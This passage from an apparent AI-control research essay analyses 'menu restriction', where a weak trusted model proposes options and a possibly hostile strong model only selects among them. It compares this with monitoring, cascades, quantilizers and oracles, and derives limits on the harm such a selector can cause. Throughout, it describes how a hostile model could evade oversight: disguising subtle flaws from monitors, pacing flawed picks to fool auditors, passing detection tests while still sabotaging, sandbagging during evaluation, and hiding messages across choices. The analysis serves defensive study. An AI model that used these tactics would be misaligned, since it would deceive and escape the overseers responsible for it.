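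The paper also considers a version of the approved-list rule that rescales the small model's probabilities over the approved tokens instead of taking replacements from the large model. This is equivalent to drawing from the small model repeatedly until an approved token comes up. This version looks more like a control measure because every token comes from the small model, but a hostile large model could still write nearly anything by approving one token at a time, since language models give almost every token some probability. If only "stop" is on the list, the output is always "stop", even though the small model gives it a probability of only 20%, and the same would be true if that probability were one in a million.

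A menu has a fixed length, so the selector can't keep requesting new options until a particular one appears. None of the speculative methods has an equivalent limit on how far the output may differ from what the small model would have written.

These methods offer little control because they treat the large model as the standard of quality and the small one as the likely source of errors. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that the most useful safeguard was a cap on tokens that the small model rates far more highly than the large one. In one setting, on a set of programming tasks, a version with this cap solved 75.9% of the tasks, compared with 50.3% without it. A control measure would instead need a cap on tokens that the strong model favours and the trusted model would hardly ever write.

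### Trusted monitoring

In *trusted monitoring*, the strong model writes the output and a weaker, trusted model scores how suspicious it looks. Operators can then block high-scoring outputs or have a person review them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

Monitoring is closer to menu restriction than cascades or speculative decoding are, because the weak model can stop an output from taking effect. But a monitor has to recognise a bad output, which a more capable model may have tried to disguise, while a menu is safe as long as the weak model did not write a bad output into it.

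This makes the two methods good at stopping different kinds of harm. If the strong model designs a flaw too subtle for the weak model to understand, a monitor would probably let it through. The flaw could appear on a menu only if the proposer wrote it by accident, which is unlikely if it takes several coordinated changes to the code. An ordinary mistake, such as a patch that only hides an error message, may well be on the menu because weak programmers often make it, but a monitor has a good chance of spotting it.

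A proposer is also easier to test in advance than a monitor. Operators can have it write 10,000 patches while the selector is switched off, and give engineers as long as they need to look for flaws. The flaw rate they find should hold for later menus, provided that the tasks are similar and the strong model hasn't influenced what the proposer reads. A monitor's success rate depends on what the strong model writes. Testers can measure how many known flaws the monitor catches, but a hostile model might produce flaws unlike any in the test.

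Monitoring is much more useful than a menu because an honest strong model can still contribute everything it knows. Where GPT-5.4 nano's menus held no working patch, a monitored strong model could write its own, and the monitor would only have to judge it. The drawbacks are false alarms, the time reviewers spend, and the risk that a harmful output will look harmless.

The table compares the arrangements.

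| Arrangement | Who writes | Who decides | Guarantee | What operators give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu restriction | The proposer | The selector, from n options | The proposer wrote every output | Any answer that the proposer did not think of |
| Cascade | The weak model on easy cases, the strong model on hard ones | The deferral rule | The strong model writes only when the rule escalates a case | Control over the hard cases |
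| Speculative decoding | Both models, token by token | The strong model, through its probabilities | The output follows the strong model's probabilities exactly | All control over the strong model's output |
| Speculative cascade | Both models, token by token | A deferral rule, which often depends on the strong model's probabilities | The output follows the mixture of the two models that the rule sets | An exact match with the strong model, and control wherever the rule defers to it |
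| Trusted monitoring | The strong model | The monitor, with people reviewing suspicious cases | The monitor scores every output before it takes effect | Reviewers' time, and protection against harm that the monitor can't recognise |

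## How much harm can a hostile selector do with a fixed menu?

A hostile selector can only pick what the proposer has written, so the harm it can do depends on how often harmful items appear on menus. A short calculation gives a firm limit on the harm from a single menu. A series of menus is harder to analyse, because picks that are harmless one at a time may do harm together. Both problems appear in work from 2017 on AI systems that only answer questions.

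### The low-bandwidth oracle

An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers, but a capable one might use them to trick or persuade people into giving it more power. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyses a deliberately pessimistic model of this danger. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from a set. At least one output would eventually lead to its release, which earns it the highest possible reward. The oracle can identify such an output, so it always chooses one.

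Their low-bandwidth oracle must instead choose from a list L of allowed answers. If no answer on L leads to the oracle's release, its best strategy is to earn its reward by answering well. The simplest list contains only "yes" and "no". To permit longer answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

In one example, L is a list of companies, and the oracle is asked which company's shares will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week, it receives a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the company it named. With five companies, the reward is 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

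The oracle's objective must include only this reward, and nothing that happens after later questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this condition crucial. Without it, the oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release.

Two oracles that answer one question each can cause the same trouble. Suppose designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, so L has 32 possible answers. To ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The combined answer belongs to L × L, the set of all pairs of answers from L. The designers' reasons for thinking each answer in L is safe don't apply to pairs. If the designers can judge the result only when they have both halves, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads it.

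Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finishing with each part before starting the next. If the designers can check the first five bits separately, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before the second one runs. The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are therefore those that split into small parts whose answers can be checked separately.

These guarantees don't apply unchanged to menu restriction. Designers would vet L before using it, but nobody vets a menu that the proposer has just written. The condition on rewards also constrains the oracle's goals, whereas the worst-case analysis of a menu assumes a selector whose goal is to do harm, possibly over many menus. Operators could restart the selector before each menu to clear its memory, but it would still see its earlier picks in the code.

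### One menu

Suppose the proposer writes a harmful item with probability p, and the n items on a menu are independent samples. A hostile selector picks a harmful item whenever the menu contains one. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the coverage formula with harm in place of success. It is at most np, the sum of the n items' probabilities of being harmful, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

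If n is 8 and p is one in a million, the limit is eight in a million. The exact figure is lower by less than one part in 100,000.

The proof doesn't depend on the selector's intelligence. A more capable selector would be better at recognising the most harmful patch, but it couldn't add one to the menu. The same argument works for any outcome, so selecting from a single menu of n options can multiply an outcome's probability by at most n compared with the proposer acting alone. This maximum is called the *amplification factor*. If the proposer would accidentally write a particular back door once in a trillion patches, a menu of eight contains it with a probability of at most eight in a trillion.

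The limit also applies to the size of the harm. The largest of eight losses can't exceed their sum, so the worst patch on a menu of eight causes, on average, at most eight times as much damage as a randomly chosen one. If the proposer's patches cause an average of $10 of damage each, a hostile selector can raise the average damage per selected patch to at most $80.

At 10,000 menus a day, a limit of eight in a million on the chance of a harmful pick per menu allows one about every 12 or 13 days. The proposer acting alone, at one in a million, would cause one about every 100 days. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since ordinary programming mistakes are far more common.

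Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derive the same formula for a system with no hostile model. Their system samples N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a *reward model*, which rates quality. The filter mistakenly passes a small share of unsafe answers. If the reward model scores those answers above every safe one, it behaves like a hostile selector. With 1% of all samples unsafe, the system then returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500.

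Their experiments show how far an ordinary selector may be from this worst case. They took 714 harmful requests from standard test sets, sampled 256 answers to each from a small open model, and had two reward models choose from the same filtered answers. With one sample per request, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256, the figure rose to 13.4% under one reward model but fell to 6.8% under the other. For a 9.1% starting rate and 256 options, the limit np is far above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the result. The outcome depended on how each reward model ranked the safe and unsafe answers, so a good record with a benign selector is no evidence of how safe the answers would be with a hostile one.

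### A series of menus and one harmful pick

Most work takes more than one choice. Suppose the selector makes ten picks in a row as the proposer repairs different parts of the billing program. Let T be the number of menus.

In the easier case, a single bad patch does all the harm, for example by deleting the payment records. Ten menus of eight give the selector 80 patches. Each is harmful with probability at most p, so by the same rule of addition, the probability that any of them is harmful is at most Tnp, or 80 in a million if p is one in a million.

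If the proposer wrote ten patches alone, the probability of such harm would be about ten in a million. Selection still multiplies that risk by only eight. More menus give both the selector and the proposer more chances to cause harm, and planning ahead doesn't help the selector much when it can't see the later menus.

### A series of menus and a harmful combination

The other case is harm that comes from a combination of patches, each of which could pass review alone. Suppose one patch gives each payment an identifier and makes the program treat any payment with a previously used identifier as already made. A patch on another menu lets the customer's browser supply the identifier, so that the program can detect a request the browser has sent twice. With both patches in place, a customer can send an old identifier with a new order and pay nothing.

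Suppose the proposer writes each of these patches once in a thousand tries when the relevant part of the program comes up. Working alone, it would produce both with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A hostile selector with a menu of eight has up to an 8/1,000 chance of finding each patch. Its chance of getting both is about 64 in a million, because the factor of eight applies once for each patch.

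If the harm requires one particular pick from each of T menus of n options, the amplification factor is nᵀ. For ten menus of eight options, this is 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824.

A general proof uses a thought experiment in which software drafts menus in advance for every choice the selector could make. The first menu has eight items, each item leads to its own second menu, and so on through ten rounds. This produces 8¹⁰ complete sequences of patches. Any one path, such as always taking item 3, gives a sequence that the proposer could have written alone, with the same probability P of being harmful. The probability that at least one sequence is harmful is therefore at most 8¹⁰ × P. The selector ends up with one of these sequences, so its chance of doing harm can't be higher than that.

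This limit is useless for realistic numbers. If the proposer alone would produce a harmful combination once in a million tasks, multiplying by 8¹⁰ gives a limit of more than 1,000 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

The real risk can also be high. Suppose the proposer writes each of the ten steps a quarter of the time. Alone, it produces the full sequence with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. But a menu of eight contains any given step with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, so a hostile selector completes all ten steps about 35% of the time. The selector depends on the steps being common. If the proposer wrote each step only once in a hundred tries, the selector would multiply the probability of the full sequence by hundreds of millions but still succeed less than once in 100 billion tasks.

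*Bits of choice* are a convenient measure of the selector's freedom. One choice among n options has log₂ n bits, and the bits from successive choices add up. A menu of eight gives the selector three bits, and ten such menus give it 30. Each bit doubles the largest possible amplification factor, so 30 bits allow a factor of at most 2³⁰, which equals 8¹⁰.

The number of those bits the selector can use depends on how many picks the harm requires. The table shows the limits for menus of eight, assuming that the other picks make no difference and that the proposer alone would cause the harm in one task in a million.

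| Picks that must fit together | Bits of choice used | Amplification factor | Highest probability with a hostile selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 in a million |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 64 in a million |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 512 in a million |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | No limit |

So the danger in a long series of menus comes from harm that the selector can assemble from many common pieces, not from length alone. Operators who want to use the scheme need some reason to believe that their program offers few opportunities for such harm.

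Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a similar limit for copyright. For any protected work, a model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce something substantially similar as a model trained without that work. With k = 3, the cap is a factor of eight, the same as for a menu of eight. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can obey this rule and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The cap applies to each output separately, so a fixed series of prompts can recover the data k bits at a time. At three bits per prompt, a passage of 3,000 bits, or a few sentences, would take 1,000 prompts.

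### Can harmless steps really do harm together?

The combinations in these examples are invented, but *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two systems may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. If each system has a different one of those two, each is safe until somebody connects them. The mathematics is simple, as the paper acknowledges, but it means that checking the parts one by one can't guarantee that the whole is safe.

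Checking pairs isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studied updates to the components of AI agents in sets of three. For each set, the researchers tested all eight combinations: no updates, each update alone, each pair, and all three. They counted a failure only if the system broke a safety rule with all three updates but was safe and still useful in the other seven versions. They found such failures on both test suites.

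If later menus didn't depend on earlier picks, ten menus of eight would contain 2,880 pairs of patches from different menus and 61,440 sets of three. Operators don't need to examine them all, because they can review the one program the selector builds. But they would then have to find a flaw that a stronger model had arranged, which menu restriction was supposed to spare them. They are still better off than if the strong model had written the code, since it had to work with the proposer's patches.

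The harm also depends on the order of actions. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in realistic software projects and judges them by the state of the project after a whole sequence of actions. It notes that resetting a database can be routine during development but catastrophic on a live service. A hostile selector might therefore pick an innocent-looking change to the program's settings and wait for a later menu to offer a reset. An engineer who rated the reset on its own would have no reason to object.

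Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to settle each part before starting the next helps somewhat. Operators could test and review the program after every pick, before the proposer drafts another menu. They would have to confirm that the patch does its own job properly, since a patch that does no harm yet may be the first half of a harmful combination. This narrows the selector's options, but if several correct patches are on the menu, the selector can still pick one that happens to be useful to it later.

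### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It is a precise version of the idea of limiting a capable chooser by tying it to a trusted source. Taylor was concerned with AI systems that pursue a badly specified goal too well. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

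A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then draws at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches zero, it behaves more like an ordinary optimiser that picks the best of all the actions the source might take.

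No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of an action a. Each action inside the top fraction q gets probability D(a)/q, so that the total is still one. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is at most D(a)/q, and actions below the boundary get none.

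If harm can't be negative, drawing from the top fraction q of the trusted source's options does at most 1/q times the source's expected harm, however badly the goal is specified. According to MIRI's announcement, drawing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as relying on the trusted source, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. If the menu is n independent samples from the source, the expected harm is at most n times the source's.

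A quantilizer with q = 1/8 always draws from the top eighth of the proposer's distribution, while the best item on a menu of eight comes from the top eighth only about 66% of the time, because the proposer may not have written anything that good. On average, the quantilizer's pick ranks at about the 94th percentile, compared with the 89th for the best item on the menu. Taylor proved that for a given cap on amplification, no method does better at the goal than a quantilizer.

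A menu is easier to enforce than an exact quantilizer, which must rank everything the trusted source might do. That ranking is impossible when the source is a language model that can write an endless variety of patches. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that sampling n actions and taking the best is almost as good and much simpler. The cap also needs no separate enforcement, because the selector can choose only from the n items it is given.

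Another approximation in the same discussion is to draw a larger sample and choose at random from the best part of it. For example, the proposer could write 80 patches, the selector could pick its preferred ten, and software could apply one of those at random. The expected number of harmful patches is 80p, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being applied, so the risk is at most 8p. The amplification factor is the same as for a menu of eight, even though the selector has ten times as many patches to choose from.

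This suits tasks where many answers are good and some are slightly better. It works poorly for a bug that only one patch in 80 fixes, because an honest selector would include that patch in its ten, but the software would apply it only one time in ten. To guarantee the right patch, the selector would have to pick directly from all 80, which would raise the amplification factor to 80.

A quantilizer's randomness also protects against harm concentrated in one action. According to *When to use quantilization*, a system that always settles on one action can suffer unlimited hidden losses if that action turns out to be the bad one, even if the system weighed its goal against how usual the action is. A selector also settles on one item from each menu, but the random draw that produced the menu still gives some protection, because the selector can choose a particular patch only when the proposer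 has written it.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading goals. In one, the system received a reward for leaning forward when it was supposed to move forward, and an ordinary optimiser leaned until it fell over. In another, the optimiser trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than the optimisers by the designer's real standard. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the leaning task, clearly beat plain imitation of human players. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

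These systems had to learn to imitate the best human recordings, so, as Carey notes, they only approximate a true quantilizer. A menu avoids this error because its items are the proposer's own outputs. The experiments are more useful as a warning that a cap on harm doesn't ensure the chooser adds anything to what the trusted source could do alone.

Repeated decisions cause the same trouble for quantilizers as for menus. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that makes two separate decisions can multiply the probability of a harmful pair of actions by 64. If it instead ranks whole pairs and draws from the top eighth, the factor stays at eight. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of a system that trades stocks every day, where connections between different days' trades can multiply the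 harm.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to chains of decisions, but it treats the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. For menus, this is the easier of the two cases, the one in which total risk grows in proportion to the number of steps. The paper doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of choices.

### What the limits assume

The exact figure of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ requires the proposer's samples to be independent. The upper limit of np doesn't, because the chance that at least one sample is harmful can never exceed the sum of their individual chances. Related mistakes can lower the risk. If the proposer misreads a bug report in the same way every time, its eight patches tend to be harmful together or not at all. If all eight patches are identical, the menu is no more likely to include a harmful patch than a single patch is to be harmful.

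The limit holds only if every item, wherever it is on the menu, has a probability of harm no higher than p. This may not be true if operators try to get a more varied menu by showing the proposer its earlier patches and asking for something different. By the seventh or eighth attempt, the proposer may have run out of sensible patches, and a value of p measured on first attempts would then be too low for the last items.

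The strong model must also have no influence on the proposer. If text from the strong model reaches the proposer's prompt and raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the risk from one menu of eight rises to about 0.8%. Even a selector that returns only numbers has some influence through its earlier picks, so for a series of menus, p must be the highest probability of harm in any situation those picks could bring about. Wachi and colleagues similarly note that their results cover only systems that sample once and then choose. They suspect that using earlier scores to guide later samples could make matters worse, but they don't estimate by how much.

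Finally, the number must be the selector's only output. If the selector can also reject a menu and ask for another, the items on every menu it sees count as options. A selector that may see up to 100 eight-patch menus before it picks has 800 patches to choose from, which raises the limit from eight in a million to 800 in a million. Operators should also control who can see the picks, because a series of choices can carry a hidden message. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises this risk even for an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

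## What if the trusted model's own mistakes are on the menu?

The limit on amplification protects well against a back door that the proposer would write once in a million patches, but poorly against ordinary mistakes. A weak model can accidentally leave a security hole in a patch, misplace the decimal point in a drug dose, or state something false in a report. An accidental security hole is as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one. A hostile selector can pick the flawed item, and anyone who investigates later will see a mistake that any model might have made.

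### How often models write insecure code

Researchers measure flaw rates by having models write programs and then attacking those programs. In BaxBench (2025), models build the server side of web applications from 28 descriptions, each in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. One set of tests checks whether the program does its job, and a set of ready-made attacks checks whether it is secure. The attacks succeed against around half of the programs that work, according to Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

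Later benchmarks give worse results. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 40 new tasks of the same kind, along with the attacks. The best model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, produced a working program 83% of the time, but only 36% of its programs both worked and withstood the attacks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of the tasks but was both working and secure on only 24.7% of them, so nearly three-quarters of its working solutions had a vulnerability.

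These figures probably overstate the flaw rate of everyday patches, because each task involves a place where programmers are known to make mistakes. But a proposer would be weaker than the models at the top of these tables. Santos de Moura and colleagues offer a closer guide, having taken 100 samples from each of 32 models on 119 short programming tasks. Among the newest flagship models, the share of samples that worked but were insecure ran from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share had fallen by 17.5 percentage points since GPT-4o, so the share for GPT-4o, an old model of the kind operators might trust, was about 30%. In eight of the nine comparisons where a company's small and large models differed significantly, the small model had the wider gap between working and secure code.

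AI coding assistants have had this problem from the start. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) found security holes in about 40% of 1,689 programs written with GitHub Copilot.

### Flaws in the billing program

Suppose 30% of the proposer's patches for the billing program contain a hidden flaw. If the flaws occur independently, all eight patches on a menu are sound with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so about 94% of menus contain at least one flawed patch. The upper limit from the last section is 8 × 30% = 240%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

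A hostile selector therefore only triples the proposer's own flaw rate, whereas it can multiply the rate of rare harms by up to eight. The outcome is still far worse. With 10,000 menus a day, the selector could apply about 9,400 flawed patches a day, but only one back door every 12 or 13 days if the proposer writes one per million patches.

Auditors who can recognise the flaws would easily catch a selector that picked a flawed patch at every chance. About 19 of every 20 picks would be flawed, compared with six if it chose at random. A careful hostile selector would instead pick flawed patches on 30% of menus and save them for the code where they do the most damage, such as the part that issues refunds. Its overall record would match that of a selector that could not tell secure patches from flawed ones. Auditors would notice something wrong only if they weighed how serious each flaw was and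 knew how well an honest model of the same ability would choose.

The 94% figure also depends on the patches' flaws being independent, but patches from the same model tend to share flaws. For example, Santos de Moura and colleagues found log injection in nearly all the working samples from most models. In this flaw, a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. If the proposer's patches always shared their flaws, only 30% of menus would contain one. Results by task in *AutoBaxBuilder* suggest that flaws are shared on some tasks and vary between patches on others. None of the 89 working versions of a polling site was safe from malicious scripts, while about half of the 105 working versions of a wiki were.

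The surrounding code can also cause several of the flaws on one menu. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had models fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and avoided the known vulnerability 91% of the time in the secure version, but 42% in the insecure one. Across five models, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. A flaw rate measured on secure code may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a neglected part of the billing program.

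### Screening the menu

Operators can put a checker between the proposer and the selector to remove patches that look flawed. The checker might be a set of tests, a program that scans code for known mistakes, or another trusted model.

Suppose the checker removes 90% of flawed patches and leaves the gaps empty. Each of the menu's eight places then has a 3% chance of holding a flawed patch, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. If the proposer refills the gaps until eight patches have passed, the chance rises to about 29%, because some flawed replacements also pass. The table shows how good a checker has to be when the proposer doesn't refill the gaps.

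| Share of flawed patches removed | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 2.4% |

Real checkers may not reach 90%. When Sun and colleagues asked frontier models to review their own insecure code, the models identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) used a language model to judge whether code was secure, and manual inspection put its accuracy at 77% to 81%. Automatic scanners can do much worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

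The table also assumes that the checker misses flaws at random. But a scanner with no rule for log injection will miss it every time, so most flaws that reach the selector are of kinds the checker can't detect. Auditors may well miss the same kinds afterwards, especially if they use the same tools.

Checkers also reject some sound patches. If a checker is right about 80% of flawed patches and 80% of sound ones, it discards about 1.1 of the 5.6 sound patches on an average menu. On a hard bug, a discarded patch may be the only one that works.

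Another approach is to lower the flaw rate before screening. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest rate of working code, gained only 1.1 points, so a reminder may help least with the kind of weak model that would write the menu.

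### Worst-of-n testing

Operators can measure their exposure to a hostile selector without running one. In *worst-of-n testing*, the proposer writes many menus, testers label every item for harm, and each menu gets the score of its worst item. If hᵢⱼ is the harm from item j on menu i, and there are M menus, the result is

(1/M) × Σᵢ maxⱼ hᵢⱼ,

which is the average harm from a selector that always picks the worst item. For the billing program, testers might label 1,000 menus of eight, or 8,000 patches. If they count any flawed patch as 1 and any sound one as 0, they should get a result of about 0.94. The average over all the patches would be 0.30, and dividing one by the other gives the real amplification factor, 3.1.

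Medical researchers already use a similar measure. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had models answer each of 60 cases ten times. To calculate a score called Worst@k, it drew k of the ten answers at random, kept the lowest mark, and averaged over the cases. This estimates how bad an unlucky answer might be, and a hostile selector could choose such an answer deliberately. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians, on which worst-case performance was a third lower than average performance.

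Testers could instead ask a strong model to play the saboteur, but the result would depend on how hard it tried, and it could hold back to look harmless. Taking the maximum assumes a saboteur that takes every opportunity the testers can see.

The test is much better at measuring common mistakes than at ruling out rare disasters. If testers find no severe harm in 1,000 menus, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of menus contain any. To confirm a rate below eight in a million with the same confidence, they would need about 375,000 clean menus, or three million labelled patches. For rare deliberate harms, operators still have to rely on the argument that the proposer has no harmful intent and on the limit on amplification.

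A worst-of-n test also depends on correctly labelling which solutions are insecure. Von Arx and colleagues ran their automatically written attacks against existing BaxBench solutions and marked more than twice as many insecure as the original expert-written attacks had. For one task, a file-search program, the experts had tested whether a user could reach files outside the permitted folder. They had overlooked that some solutions put the user's search text into a system command, where it could run as code. Manual review of all 71 new attacks found only one unsound, so most of the extra flaws were probably real. A worst-of-n test with the original labels would have missed them, but a strong selector might find them.

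False alarms distort the result in the other direction, and judging each menu by the worst of its eight patches magnifies the effect. If testers wrongly flag 5% of sound patches, 34% of sound menus will appear to contain a flaw. Even careful graders' judgements of harm can be unreliable. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people independently graded 128 medical answers and agreed 82.8% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. Because each gave most answers the same rating, chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.22.

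Even perfect labels would miss harm caused by combining patches if testers judged each patch separately. The two patches that together let customers reuse a payment identifier could each be labeled clean. Testers can assemble whole programs from successive menus and attack those, but there are far too many possible sequences to try.

### The same menu with an honest selector

An honest selector can avoid the flaws that a hostile one would seek out. If it recognises every flaw, it applies a flawed patch only when all eight are flawed. If each patch independently has a 30% chance of being flawed, the probability of that is 0.3⁸, or about once in 15,000 menus. The proposer alone would apply a flawed patch on 30% of tasks, and a hostile selector would on 94%. The menu makes the program much safer or much less safe depending on whether the selector is honest or hostile. Shared flaws narrow the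 range at both ends, since an honest selector can't avoid a flaw that every patch contains.

Real selectors fall short of that ideal. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of functions from real software, one with a known vulnerability and the other with the fix. The models could reply only with "A" or "B", much as a selector returns only a number. When the prompt didn't mention security, the models picked the secure version of C and C++ functions between 48% and 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6%. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only about two points.

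Specialised training can also help with the choice. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trained a model to score code for security and used it to choose among 20 candidate solutions. The solutions it chose were both correct and secure more often than those the writing model had given the highest probability.

Damie and colleagues suggest that a score well below 50% may indicate malice. A high score is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a hostile selector needs the same skill to find the flawed patch. A hostile selector that recognised the test could pick the secure function every time and still choose patch 5 in the billing program.

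## How much of the strong model's ability gets through?

If no item on the menu works, every choice fails, so a selector's success rate can't exceed coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between coverage and the actual success rate the *generation-verification gap*.

The success rate equals coverage multiplied by the hit rate, which is how often the selector picks a good option when the menu has one. A stronger selector can raise only the hit rate, which was already 96.7% when GPT-5.4 nano chose among its own eight patches.

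### What a small error rate costs

Hit rates are often much lower than nano's. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), a model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions. An answer picked at random was right 20.9% of the time, and the most common answer was right 45.5% of the time. A perfect judge reached 77.2%, exactly matching coverage. When Hou reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the success rate fell to 53.1%. With 30% reversed, it fell to 28.7%.

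A 10% error rate does so much damage because wrong answers to a hard question greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose only one of the 32 answers is right. The judge accepts it 90% of the time, but also accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers. If software picks at random among the accepted answers, it picks the right one only about 27% of the time. With the same judge and a menu of eight that has one right answer, it would do so about 65% of the time. A longer menu raises coverage, but it also adds wrong answers that an imperfect selector may choose.

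### Weak proposers with strong judges

The first experiment to split the roles between a weak and a strong model used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) split each puzzle into three steps. At each step, one model proposed possible calculations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and a judge assessed whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. Software then kept the five most promising partial solutions.

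With GPT-3.5 as both proposer and judge, the method solved 19% of 100 fairly hard puzzles. With GPT-4 in both roles, it solved 74%. Replacing only the GPT-3.5 judge with GPT-4 raised the score from 19% to 31%, a gain of 12 points, while replacing only the proposer raised it to 64%, a gain of 45.

The 31% score still beat GPT-4 answering directly, which solved 7.3% of the puzzles, but the search allowed many more attempts. When Yao and colleagues instead drew 100 separate answers per puzzle from GPT-4, with its reasoning written out, at least one was right for 49% of them.

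*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the swap with Meta's Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It added a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, in which the player must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The table combines the two experiments.

| Proposer | Judge | Game of 24, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023) | Game of 24, Llama 8B and 70B (2024) | Knights and Knaves, Llama 8B and 70B (2024) |
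|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 19% | 1.29% | 20.50% |
| Weak | Strong | 31% | 1.85% | 21.33% |
| Strong | Weak | 64% | 33.38% | 52.00% |
| Strong | Strong | 74% | 33.76% | 52.00% |

On the Game of 24, the 8B proposer with a 70B judge did slightly worse than the 8B model answering directly, which solved 2.28% of the puzzles. The judge could choose only from the proposed steps, and fewer than a quarter of the proposed first and second steps could still lead to 24. In the last step, where the proposer had to combine three equations into one, small models often copied an example from the prompt.

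Knights and Knaves puzzles show the loss of ability more directly. The 70B model solved about 40% of them by itself, and the 8B model solved about 18%. When the 70B model could only judge the 8B model's proposals, the pair solved 21%, which closed about a sixth of the gap between the two models.

Part of this result is specific to these older models. The 70B model was hardly better at judging than the 8B model, so using it as the judge was unlikely to help much. Chen and colleagues also tried artificial judges whose accuracy they could set. Success rose with the judge's accuracy, and it rose most on the Game of 24 when the proposer was strong. A modern selector that judges better should therefore help more than the table suggests, but only where the proposer supplies good options.

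### Why weak models' mistakes are easier to spot

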